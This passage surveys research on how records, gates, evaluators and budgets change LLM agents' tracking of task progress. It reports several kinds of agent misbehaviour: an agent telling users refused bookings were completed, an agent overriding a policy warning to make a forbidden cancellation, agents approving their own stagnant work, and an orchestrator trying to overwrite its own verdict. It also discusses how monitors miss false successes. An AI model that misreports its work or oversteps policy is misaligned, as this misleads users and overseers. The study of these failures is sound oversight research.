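These gaps depend partly on the scoring. An agent sometimes declined a step but cited its completion code and the new work-order number in the refusal, which the main scoring counts as a booking. When Zhang and colleagues counted such replies as refusals, Qwen3-235B's success on ten-step projects was 50% with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. Under this scoring, the checklist produced more than half of the total improvement, and neither of the later gains was statistically significant.

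A version with real tools avoids this ambiguity, because the agent acts by calling a tool that writes to a file. In 50 ten-step runs per condition, Qwen3-235B's success rate was 34% with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with the instruction and 98% with the gate. The checklist cut repeated steps from 39 to 2. Most of the remaining errors were steps the agent carried out too early or without a request. An accurate record therefore changed the agent's behaviour, but it prevented repeated steps far better than it prevented these other errors.

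The gate's high scores are little evidence of the agent's judgment, because a program with no memory that tries to book every requested step scores 99% behind the same gate. The gate can stop an agent from acting on a mistake without correcting the mistake, and the agent may still misreport what happened. Qwen3.6-35B learned of each refused booking only on the next turn, and its messages made 70 of its 86 refused bookings look completed to the user. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn, so that the agent could rewrite its reply, no such messages remained and success was unchanged.

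The instruction and the gate also used fewer tokens than the checklist. With the checklist, Qwen3-235B used about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens as with the transcript only, because the full list accumulated in the conversation. With the instruction or the gate, it used about as many tokens as with the transcript only, or fewer, because its answers were shorter.

These results measure whether agents follow a record. Zhang and colleagues never asked the agents how much of the project was complete or how confident they were, so the results cannot show whether a record improves calibration. The conversations were scripted, with one cooperative user, and covered only two kinds of project. In the second, a software release, the checklist did not help Qwen3-235B, which succeeded in 48% of runs with the transcript and 44% with the checklist. The instruction and the gate still helped.

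### Reasoning and stronger models

Reasoning narrowed the gaps by improving the weaker conditions. On ten-step projects, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate with only the transcript from 38% to 80%, and the remaining differences between neighbouring conditions could be due to chance. On 15-step projects, the checklist still gave a clear advantage over the transcript. The instruction and the gate did not differ significantly at any project size.

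Reasoning helped much less when the brief did not say that each step happens only once. Without that sentence, Qwen3-235B succeeded in under 30% of its runs with only the transcript. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, used reasoning and no external record, and succeeded in 16 of 32 runs without the sentence and all 32 with it. This supports the view that capable models need little bookkeeping, at least when the rules are clear and the whole job fits in the context window.

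When the rules are unclear, a record can still help a strong model. In an earlier set of runs that also lacked the sentence, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning succeeded in 12 of 32 runs with the transcript and 30 of 32 with the checklist.

Stronger models were also more likely to follow an instruction not to carry out a step. Without reasoning, Qwen3.6-35B followed 85% of these instructions, Qwen3-235B followed 95%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all of them. A gate adds less when the agent already follows such instructions.

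### The ledger the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also tested the unchecked self-ledger on Qwen3-235B without reasoning. With the self-ledger, the agent succeeded in 70% of ten-step runs and 79% of 15-step runs, compared with 55% and 59% when it saw the accurate checklist.

They tentatively suggest that writing down a status constrains an agent's behaviour more strongly than reading one. Some of their other results fit this. Repeats rose from 21% to 79% when they replayed the trap turns with the agent's earlier booking reply erased, and to 36% when they reworded that reply as ordinary prose. The agent seems to give particular weight to its own earlier booking. But keeping a ledger may also help because it makes the agent think about each step's status as it replies.

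Under the more lenient scoring, the ledger's lead over the checklist shrinks to two points on ten-step projects (81% against 79%) and three points on 15-step ones (80% against 77%). Its lead over the transcript alone is much larger under either scoring, which is evidence against the strict view that a record helps only when something other than the agent checks it.

The agent still repeated 27 steps across the ten-step runs and 21 across the 15-step runs. In nearly all the cases where it repeated the step the user had just mentioned, it had already marked that step done in its own ledger. Those entries were correct, so a verifier checking the ledger would have found no error. Preventing these repeats required something that acted on the entries.

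### Airline rules

The gate also helped on a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues did not design. In the airline part of τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The booking system in that test accepts changes that the airline's policy forbids, so the agent has to apply the policy itself.

Showing the agent how the rules applied to the current booking raised success to 52%, and a warning that the agent could override raised it to 49%. The differences in success among these three methods could be due to chance. But in 100 runs, 26 forbidden changes got through with no help, 4 with the rules shown, 8 with the warning and none with the gate. In one run, the agent overrode the warning and cancelled a reservation as a "goodwill gesture" because the simulated customer said a colleague had promised it.

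The gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which attempted a forbidden change in 3.5% of runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of Qwen3.6-35B's errors were wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight, and the gate could not detect these errors.

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports similar gains on the same airline tasks from hand-written rules that block actions. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini and from 61.2% to 71.6% with GPT-5.2. A repeat with new runs gave almost the same gain for GPT-4o mini, but the GPT-5.2 test was not repeated. One rule accounted for nearly all of GPT-4o mini's gain and was right every time it blocked an action, while another was right only 5% of the time. The rules added little in a retail test where the tools already refused forbidden actions.

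### When an entry is wrong

The more strongly a record controls the agent, the more damage a wrong entry can do. Zhang and colleagues randomly corrupted the gate's record by adding false "done" marks, deleting true ones and removing prerequisites. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 corruptions per run, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5.

A false "done" mark was the most harmful corruption. Among runs with a single corruption, all 12 with a false "done" mark failed, compared with 7 of 14 with a deleted mark and none of 16 with a missing prerequisite. The gate's refusals caused only a small part of the damage. More often, the agent obeyed an instruction to skip a step it still had to do, even though the conversation contained no booking for that step. Zhang and colleagues calculated that rebuilding the "done" marks from the log of receipts would have restored the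 right decision in nearly every affected case.

An entry can also mislead an agent that is free to ignore it. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks that depended on a stored fact, such as whether a branch of the code was protected against overwriting. With the correct record, the agent acted correctly and safely in 80.7% of cases. When that one record was wrong, this rate fell to 38.7%, and the share of cases with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. When the record was removed, the agent acted correctly and safely in 45.3% of cases and unsafely in 9.3%.

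The agent was therefore correct about 35 percentage points more often with the correct record than with no record, twice the checklist's gain for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects. The gain was probably larger because Zhang and colleagues' agents could find everything in the conversation, whereas this agent lost the fact when the record disappeared. An agent reminded to inspect the current files was still correct only 42.0% of the time on a second set of cases with wrong records.

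Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, found that even a receipt helps only if it is true. They stopped runs just after an agent had changed an application's database. They then varied separately whether the change had really taken effect and whether the receipt reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, with these average success rates:

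| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| Change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A false report of failure can lead an agent to do the work twice. In the tasks where the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure report, compared with about 4% after a true success report. The wording may explain part of the effect, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the application's ordinary reply.

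In another test, an agent had already saved a wrong value. Pakhomov and colleagues left the error in place and gave the next model the correct value in one of two ways. When a note beside the visible error gave the correct value, the model got 66% of the next few items right, compared with 51% when the note was neutral. When they instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% when the history still showed the error. Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain why more of this loss came from other items than from the one whose history they rewrote.

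An agent may also have no way to notice a wrong entry. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), researchers altered an agent's progress entry just after it had written its plan, before it had gathered any evidence that could contradict the plan. The agent followed the altered plan to the end. When they altered a fact the agent had stored before its conversation history was reset, the agent never recovered, because the history that could have exposed the error was gone.

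### When the request needs interpretation

A correct record can still produce a wrong instruction if the module misinterprets the user's request. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, changing "place the main equipment order", for example, to "the major equipment acquisition". The module still identified the right step about 98% of the time, but success fell from 92% to 58% with the instruction and from 100% to 78% with the gate. In a typical failure, the module matched the request to a different step that was already done and told the agent not to redo it, so the agent left the requested step undone. Success with the transcript or the checklist did not change significantly, because the agent interpreted the request itself.

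Interpretation matters even more in a benchmark that Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, built to test whether agents remember to do things at the right time. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks. Some become due when something happens in the story, others at a set time, and others when information appears in a source that the agent has to check, such as email. The main score is

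$$\text{F1}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ counts actions taken when due, $FP$ counts actions taken when not due, and $FN$ counts due actions that the agent missed. Averaged over eight models, the best of Liu and Gabriel's setups scored 0.65. A to-do ledger that the agent kept itself scored 0.63 and produced the fewest false positives among the competitive setups.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same week with their own conditions and two versions of the gate. One refused any action that the module did not think was due. The other refused only tasks that the record marked as done or cancelled. The scores are averages of four runs:

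| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agent's own ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on what seems due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the agent the record did best here, although for the smaller model it only tied with the instruction. It also beat the agent's own ledger, which had done better on the procurement projects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that over a long week with frequent changes, an agent's own ledger misses updates that the system's record includes. The checklist also showed the agent what each task was waiting for, and Qwen3-235B's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one.

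The instruction did worse for Qwen3-235B because the module was right only 72% of the time when it flagged a task as due, and the agent generally acted on those flags. With Qwen3.6-35B, the module missed most of the due tasks. The gate that relied on the module blocked about 21 actions per run, about 17 of which were due.

The checklist did not make Qwen3-235B look for information it lacked. The agent missed all 15 tasks that depended on checking a source such as email, even though the checklist included the condition for each one.

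## Who should decide that an entry is true?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a single false "done" mark was enough to make a run fail, so it matters who decides what the record contains. The agent can judge its own entries. A second model can judge them from what the agent produced, such as its transcript, files and final message. Or an evaluator can check the outside world directly, for instance by searching the accounting system for invoice 42.

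*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) calls an evaluator in-band if it sees only what the agent has produced, and out-of-band if it reads the state of the world with its own tools. An evaluator can be in-band even if it is a second model. If the agent writes that the accounting system accepted the invoice, a model that reads only this sentence can assess how plausible the claim is but cannot check it.

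### A second model reading the agent's work

Moving the judgment to a fresh context removes one source of leniency. Khullar and colleagues found that models overrate work that appears in their own turns of a conversation. They also tested code patches produced by following malicious instructions hidden in the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own work. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the work had little effect.

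*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a judge whose work it is rating can change the score. Ten models rated sets of story ingredients that the models had picked from a fixed list. Without labels, the judges did not favour their own picks once the analysis allowed for the quality of the picks and the strictness of each judge. But a set labelled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than one labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Story ingredients have no right answer, so the effect may be smaller for invoices. Still, it takes little effort to give the judge a fresh context and not tell it who did the work.

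Some products already separate doing the work from checking it. Claude Code's /goal command keeps the agent working until it meets a stated condition. According to Anthropic, a fresh model checks the condition after every turn, whereas Codex's Goal mode lets Codex decide whether the condition is met. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar grader that works in its own context window and compares the output with a written standard. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends /goal for tasks with verifiable exit criteria.

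An agent's account can still mislead a separate judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested whether five models could tell false successes from real ones in customer-service transcripts. None achieved an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. Confident language about completion raised the ratings given by the three judges examined for this effect, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

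A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on new tasks. People who reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. The classifier had partly learned each business's vocabulary, so its AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now out of date.

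### A sign-up page with simulated users

Park and Choi, two independent researchers, ran a small pilot to test whether a better in-band judge can make up for not seeing the outside world. An agent edited a web app's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing copy to get more people to sign up. In each cycle it proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live, and the harness undid rejected ones. Three evaluators each governed three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in all. The agent used the same model throughout.

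The sign-ups came from a simulator rather than the public. It calculated the probability of signing up from four properties of the live pages: whether they had a clear prompt to sign up, how large they were, how many steps they required and how long the copy was. It then counted the sign-ups in a fixed group of simulated users. It reused the same random draws in every cycle of a run, so any rise or fall in sign-ups came from changes to the pages.

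The agent and the simulator ran in separate containers, on networks with no route between them. The simulator could read the agent's pages, but the agent could not reach the simulator or its stored results. Before every run, Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret string from the simulator's network. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every cycle and never found it.

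The evaluators differed in what they could see:

- The self-evaluator relied on the agent's own claim. It accepted any actual edit for which the agent gave a reason.
- The in-band judge was a stronger model than the agent. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but no sign-up figures. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
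- The out-of-band evaluator accepted a change only if the simulator's sign-up count rose. It then gave the agent the verdict and the count.

The average starting count was 33 sign-ups. These were the results:

| | Self-evaluator | In-band judge | Out-of-band evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes accepted, out of 18 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| Accepted changes that did not raise sign-ups | 56% | 44% | 0%, by design |
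| Real improvements rejected | 0% | 38% | 0%, by design |
| Best sign-up count reached (average) | 95 | 100 | 113 |
| Final sign-up count (average) | 77 | 87 | 113 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them produced either no gain or a loss. In one run, it removed unnecessary steps and rewrote the landing page, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three cycles. It then added customer praise and an extra form field, and sign-ups fell to 91. The self-evaluator accepted all six changes.

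The in-band judge was more critical, but 44% of the changes it accepted lowered sign-ups. It accepted one new page section as a clean improvement, but the added page weight reduced sign-ups by 23. It also rejected 38% of the real improvements, including two rewrites that it judged to have broken links but that raised sign-ups by 15 and 16. The judge could measure the size of a page, but nothing it read showed how much the simulated users disliked heavy pages.

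These percentages rest on too few cases to show that the judge did better or worse than chance. It accepted nine changes, of which four were regressions, and rejected three of eight improvements. The out-of-band evaluator used the same sign-up count that Park and Choi used to score it, so its zeros are not findings. Park and Choi also chose how strongly the simulated users reacted to each property, and different choices would have changed the size of the gap.

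Park and Choi's definition of an error also affects the result. They first planned to count only accepted changes that left sign-ups exactly the same. By that definition, no evaluator made any errors, because every unproductive change that the self-evaluator and the judge accepted reduced sign-ups. Counting losses as errors makes more sense, and they disclose the change in definition.

### When success is visible in the work

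Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a goal that an evaluator could check by reading the pages. The goal had five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of copy. The same judge now made no errors. It accepted changes that met another requirement and rejected the wording tweaks that the agent kept proposing after all five were met. Half of the changes that the self-evaluator accepted still achieved nothing, though here they did no harm.

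This supports the idea that the judge failed the first task because it lacked the evidence it needed. But counting words and steps is also much easier than predicting how people will react to a page, so the difficulty of the first task could also explain the failure.

In another test, Park and Choi kept the out-of-band evaluator but withheld the sign-up figures, telling the agent only whether each change had been accepted. The average final count was 110, close to the 113 with full feedback. The benefit seems to have come mainly from blocking bad changes, although three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from the figures.

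An outside measure can be wrong too. When the agent removed a step that verified email addresses, simulated sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified users. The rejection counted as an error in the experiment, but a real company might well agree with the judge. Real sign-up figures are also noisy and slow to arrive. A gate that requires an immediate rise could therefore reject good changes, as well as maintenance that was never meant to raise sign-ups.

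### Logs that the agent cannot overwrite

The pilot came from one anonymous deployment, in which an agent ran a consumer website for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent approved its own cycles whenever they produced a new way of analysing the situation. All 57 cycles that it evaluated passed, while visits, sign-ups and payments were zero or flat. The agent recognised the stagnation, but this could count as another new analysis. After an out-of-band evaluator began to require real results, the agent shifted from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles.

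Based on this case, Park and Choi also recommend keeping state in append-only logs, where an agent can add entries but cannot change old ones. The harness then calculates the current status from the full log. If an agent could overwrite the status of invoice 42, it could replace "rejected" with "accepted" and leave no sign that anything had gone wrong. In an append-only log, the rejection would remain, and a later reader could ask what had changed. Such a log would also have stopped Abdo and Brom's orchestrator from trying to replace its own verdict, though it could still have added a new one.

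An append-only log preserves false entries as well as true ones, so it still needs an evaluator. Park and Choi present the advice as a design note from a single deployment and did not test it in their experiment.

### Anthropic's evaluator and its contract

Anthropic's three-agent harness also used an evaluator that did not rely on the generator's account of its own work. Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify success. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract. The contract turned the planner's general description into behaviour that the evaluator could test.

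The evaluator clicked through the application in a browser and tested its database and the interfaces between its parts. It then graded the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of the faults.

The evaluator was too lenient in early runs, even though it had access to the running application. It found real problems, reasoned that they were minor, and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, found cases where its judgment differed from the engineer's own, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds of this, the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

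The engineer found it much easier to tune a separate evaluator to be sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. But a person had to supply the standard for that tuning. For visual design, the engineer gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores. Later versions generally scored higher, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. The evaluator's feedback on the music program was less useful where musical taste mattered, because Claude cannot hear.

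In one comparison, the full harness and a single agent received the same one-sentence request for a program for making video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its game did not respond to the player's input. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play. The comparison covers only one request. The harness also had a planner and attempted more features, so the evaluator alone does not account for the extra cost or the better result.

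### Ledgers written by a second model

Sometimes the transcript contains the necessary evidence but is too long to reread for every question. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had one model, the writer, turn each finished transcript into a ledger of what the agent did. A reader later checked the ledger against rules the writer had never seen, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. The writer recorded facts but gave no verdict, so the reader could not copy an earlier judgment.

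The test used 900 transcripts with eight sets of rules. The same 12-billion-parameter model wrote and read the ledgers. The best ledger was a chronological prose account of about 1,100 tokens. On four sets of rules, the model was significantly more accurate when it read this ledger than when it reread the whole transcript. On the other four, there was no significant difference.

On one set of rules that required the reader to combine several facts, AUROC was 0.78 with the ledger and 0.71 with the transcript. The reader with the ledger also beat a 31-billion-parameter model that read the transcript. Most of the gain came from the rule about unmentioned email recipients. The ledger's brevity may have helped, because adding the full log of actions back to it lowered accuracy on this set. But the larger model did better with the transcript on another set, where it had to count orders and add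 up amounts.

How many tokens a ledger saves depends on how often people reuse it. For the longest group of transcripts, checking one rule took about 34,000 tokens with a new ledger and 30,000 without one. Checking eight rules separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading the transcripts for each rule. If all the rules are available at once, a model can check them in a single reading, and the ledger loses much of its advantage.

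A ledger is useful only if it keeps the details needed to answer later questions. Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a form with fixed sections, in which the writer combined ten purchases into one line and left out the amounts. Those ledgers included the recipient, amount or file for only 30% of the actions, compared with 71% in the prose ledgers.

Even the prose ledger failed when the evidence was elsewhere in the transcript. In computer-use tasks, much of the evidence was in long file contents and command outputs, and AUROC was 0.77 with the ledger, compared with 0.90 with the full transcript. The ledger also did worse on rules about the content of messages. In telecom tasks, where customers could change settings themselves, the ledger often left out who had acted, so the reader blamed the agent for the customer's actions.

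These ledgers are in-band, because the writer reads only the transcript. The transcript was enough for most of the rules, since their correct answers came from tool results in the same transcripts. But if a tool gave a false confirmation, the writer would record it as true. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original transcripts, because every later check of the ledger will miss any fact it omits. They did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer.

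### Matching the evaluator to the evidence

An evaluator can settle a question only if it has access to the evidence. For the five page requirements, the evidence was in the pages, and for the rule about email recipients, it was in the transcript. To find out whether the video game worked, someone had to play it. One job can need more than one evaluator. In the invoice job, a model can read the transcript to check whether the agent followed the steps in the order the user requested, but checking whether invoice 42 is in the accounting system requires querying that system.

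*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a verifier for agents that operate computers. The verifier treats the agent's closing message as "asserted" evidence, which can suggest where to look but cannot show that the agent met a requirement. A file or database that the verifier reads itself is "attested" evidence. The verifier rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion, more than a judge that relied on screenshots. On Android tasks, it judged 90.5% of runs correctly, compared with 78.4% for the screenshot judge. It could not decide 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the environment, and the accuracy figure counts these as verdicts of failure.

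A program that can read the application's state directly may be more reliable than a model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such programs agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model that read the transcript and screenshots agreed on 95. The model could miss small visual differences, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell that belonged in separate cells.

A model with access to the outside world still has to decide what to check. In another system called *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), judges can request checks in the live environment. Without special training, judges ranging from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict about 68% to 70% of the time. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide. GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, although finding one slide without notes would have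 proved that the agent failed. Training the 4-billion-parameter model to choose its checks and decide when to stop raised its accuracy to 74%.

A judge that looks only at the outside world can also miss things that the transcript would reveal. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested how well the same model detected harm, rather than task completion, when given the transcript, access to the state the agent left behind, or both. The transcript and the final state each exposed cases that the other did not, and neither was better in every environment. Combining the verdicts of two separate judges caught more harm than giving one judge both sources. This was because the judge with both sources looked up less for itself and missed more than the judge that saw only the final state.

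## Do explicit budgets correct estimates of time, cost and remaining effort?

The harness counts the calls, tokens or minutes in a budget, so the figures are right whatever the agent believes, and the question of who should decide whether an entry is true doesn't arise. But the agent still has to judge whether the remaining budget is enough to finish the job.

Let $B$ be the whole allowance, $C_k$ the amount spent by step $k$, and $C_T$ the amount the agent will have spent when the job is done. Then

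$$\text{allowance left}=B-C_k \qquad\qquad \text{effort still needed}=C_T-C_k$$

The harness can calculate exactly how much of the allowance is left, but not how much effort the job still needs, because $C_T$ is unknown until the job ends. In the invoice job, the budget line shows that 30 submissions remain, but the 18 outstanding invoices might take 18 submissions or 50.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a current product in which a developer gives Claude a number of tokens for a job and Anthropic's servers show the model a running countdown. In the guide's example, Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a codebase for security problems. It generates 5,000 tokens, reads a 2,800-token tool result, generates 4,000 more, reads another 1,200 and writes a 6,000-token report. The countdown ends at about 81,000. That figure is reliable, but Claude can't tell from it whether 19,000 tokens were enough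 for a proper check.

### Estimating time

A language model has no internal clock, and its speed depends on hardware it cannot observe. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their estimates were not significantly related to the actual times.

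The models also struggled to say which of two tasks would take longer. GPT-5 was right on only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, which suggests that it was judging time by difficulty. On six multi-step agent tasks, such as debugging a project, estimates made beforehand were off by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o reported 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes. Six tasks is a very small sample, and all four models are now out of date.

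Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer agents, which could check the time, on 222 tasks. They compared each agent's forecast with a separate run that had no time limit. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63% to 83% of them were too high.

The agents were much better at estimating how long a finished run had taken. Their estimates were almost exact when they could call a tool that gave the elapsed time. They also did well from an ordinary transcript, which contains timestamps and the durations of tool calls. When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two models were off by a factor of about 2.6. A record of time therefore corrects agents' estimates of finished runs, but agents that could read a clock still made poor forecasts.

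An agent can also run for the requested time without using it well. Asked to work for a set period, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, while Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. Of 49 on-time Astra runs on agent tasks, 14 appeared to finish the work early and then waited until the time was up. On nearly two thirds of tasks, each agent scored the same when given the longest time as when given the shortest, which was typically a sixteenth as long.

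### What the Budget Tracker changed

Tool-call budgets affect the work more directly, because each search can bring in new evidence. Liu and colleagues gave web-search agents 100 searches and 100 page visits per question, with and without their Budget Tracker. The tracker shows the agent running counts and, at the start, gives brief advice on how to use its tools at different levels of remaining budget. The agents answered hard research questions from three benchmarks, one in Chinese. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the tracker, averaged over three runs.

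| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | HLE-Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.6 / 14.6 | 31.5 / 32.9 | 20.5 / 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.7 / 10.7 | 26.5 / 28.7 | 14.7 / 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2 / 14.0 | 29.1 / 31.1 | 20.5 / 23.0 |

Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The advice may have contributed as much as the counts, since both were added at once.

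On BrowseComp, the tracker led Gemini 2.5 Pro to use more of a small budget and answer more accurately. Without the tracker, raising the budget from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased accuracy from 10.3% to 12.6%, and the agent made only about 14 searches per question at the larger budget. With the tracker and a budget of 10, accuracy was 12.8%, at about two thirds of the cost of the larger budget without it. This was still about 31% more expensive than a budget of 10 without the tracker, because the agent searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages.

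Liu and colleagues did not ask the agents how many calls they would need or how likely they were to be right. The results therefore support the claim that displaying a budget changes how agents use their calls, but they do not show that it makes agents better at judging their progress.

A count also cannot show whether an agent makes its calls on the right questions. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' answers with and without a web search. On one set of 500 questions, GPT-5.5 chose to search for 32% and scored 0.85, the same as with no searches. The best possible choices, known only in hindsight, would have been to search for 39%, for a score of 0.94. A count would have shown nearly the right number of searches, but GPT-5.5 often searched on questions where searching did not help.

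### Predicting how much budget a job still needs

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can revise a forecast of their budget use as they work and warn when they can't finish within the budget. They recorded each agent's run without telling the agent about a budget limit. They then replayed the run to the same model one turn at a time, told it how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model had to give a lower and an upper bound or declare the task impossible within the budget.

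This is close to a direct test of whether an exact count corrects the forecast. Five models attempted box-pushing puzzles and web research under token limits, software fixes under a turn limit, and simulated warehouse management under limits on money, weeks and storage space.

Lin and colleagues count a range as a hit if it contains the true remaining amount $R$. A model could hit every time with a huge range, so they also use a score that takes width into account. A hit scores

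$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{upper bound}-\text{lower bound}}{R}\right)$$

and a miss scores zero. If the agent really needs another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, while a forecast of 500 to 1,500 scores nothing.

Most of the models' ranges did not contain the true amount. The best result was 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the warehouse task, and most others were well below 40%. For every model on every task, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. Time forecasts were mostly too high, perhaps because models base them on how long people take, and people work more slowly. A model could therefore overestimate how many minutes a job will take while underestimating how much work is left.

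Models that succeeded more often were not much better at forecasting. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its predicted ranges contained the actual value 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its ranges contained the actual value 36.5% of the time. Lin and colleagues report an overall correlation of about 0.35 between success and budget awareness. They apply this figure to the accuracy of the ranges in one place and to the judgment of feasibility in another, so it is only rough evidence that the link is weak.

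The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings were worth acting on. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had stopped each run as soon as the model declared it impossible. Depending on the model, this rule would have stopped 37% to 58% of failed runs. It would have saved from 28% (Opus 4.7) to 64% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the tokens used on failed runs. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The rule would have saved most on the warehouse and software tasks and almost nothing on the research questions, where runs were short. These savings don't account for the tokens needed to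 ask for a forecast at every turn.

Training improved the model's feasibility judgments more easily than its ranges. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good forecasts for the box-pushing puzzles, and its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges contained the true amount 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after a further stage that rewarded good forecasts.

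After training, the same model scored above 47% on research questions (57%) and warehouse costs (79%), but 0% on software fixes. It could also exceed 90% on the puzzles if trained to give ranges 1,000 tokens wide, but ranges that wide are of little use when the whole budget is 2,500 tokens. The skill transferred poorly to new kinds of task, where models kept only 17% to 36% of the score they had earned on the task they trained for.

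### Context anxiety and the reset

A displayed budget may also make an agent stop too soon. Engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and rush its decisions as it approached the limit of its context window. It sometimes left tasks unfinished although it had plenty of room. According to Fortune (2025), they found that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that its wrong estimates are very precise.

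This is surprising because Anthropic's *Context windows* lists Sonnet 4.5 as one of only two models that automatically receive an exact count of the space remaining. The model sees its total allowance at the start and an update after each tool call. If Cognition's agent received these figures, they did not correct its estimate, and they may have contributed to the rush by drawing attention to the limit.

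To fix this, Cognition turned on a version of the model with a window of a million tokens but stopped each run at 200,000, so the model appeared to have far more room than it could use. The shortcuts disappeared, so in this case an agent behaved better with a false impression of its budget than with an accurate one.

Anthropic instead used context resets in its earlier harness. Compaction alone had not been enough, because the same agent continues with a shortened history and may keep wrapping up early. The resets stopped the early endings, but they made the harness more complicated, used more tokens and added some delay. They also made the work depend on how complete the written handoff was.

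Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the same harness was run with Claude Opus 4.5, the habit of ending work early was gone and the resets were "dead weight". The engineer who built the later three-agent harness says more cautiously that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the habit. Neither account gives a count of early endings.

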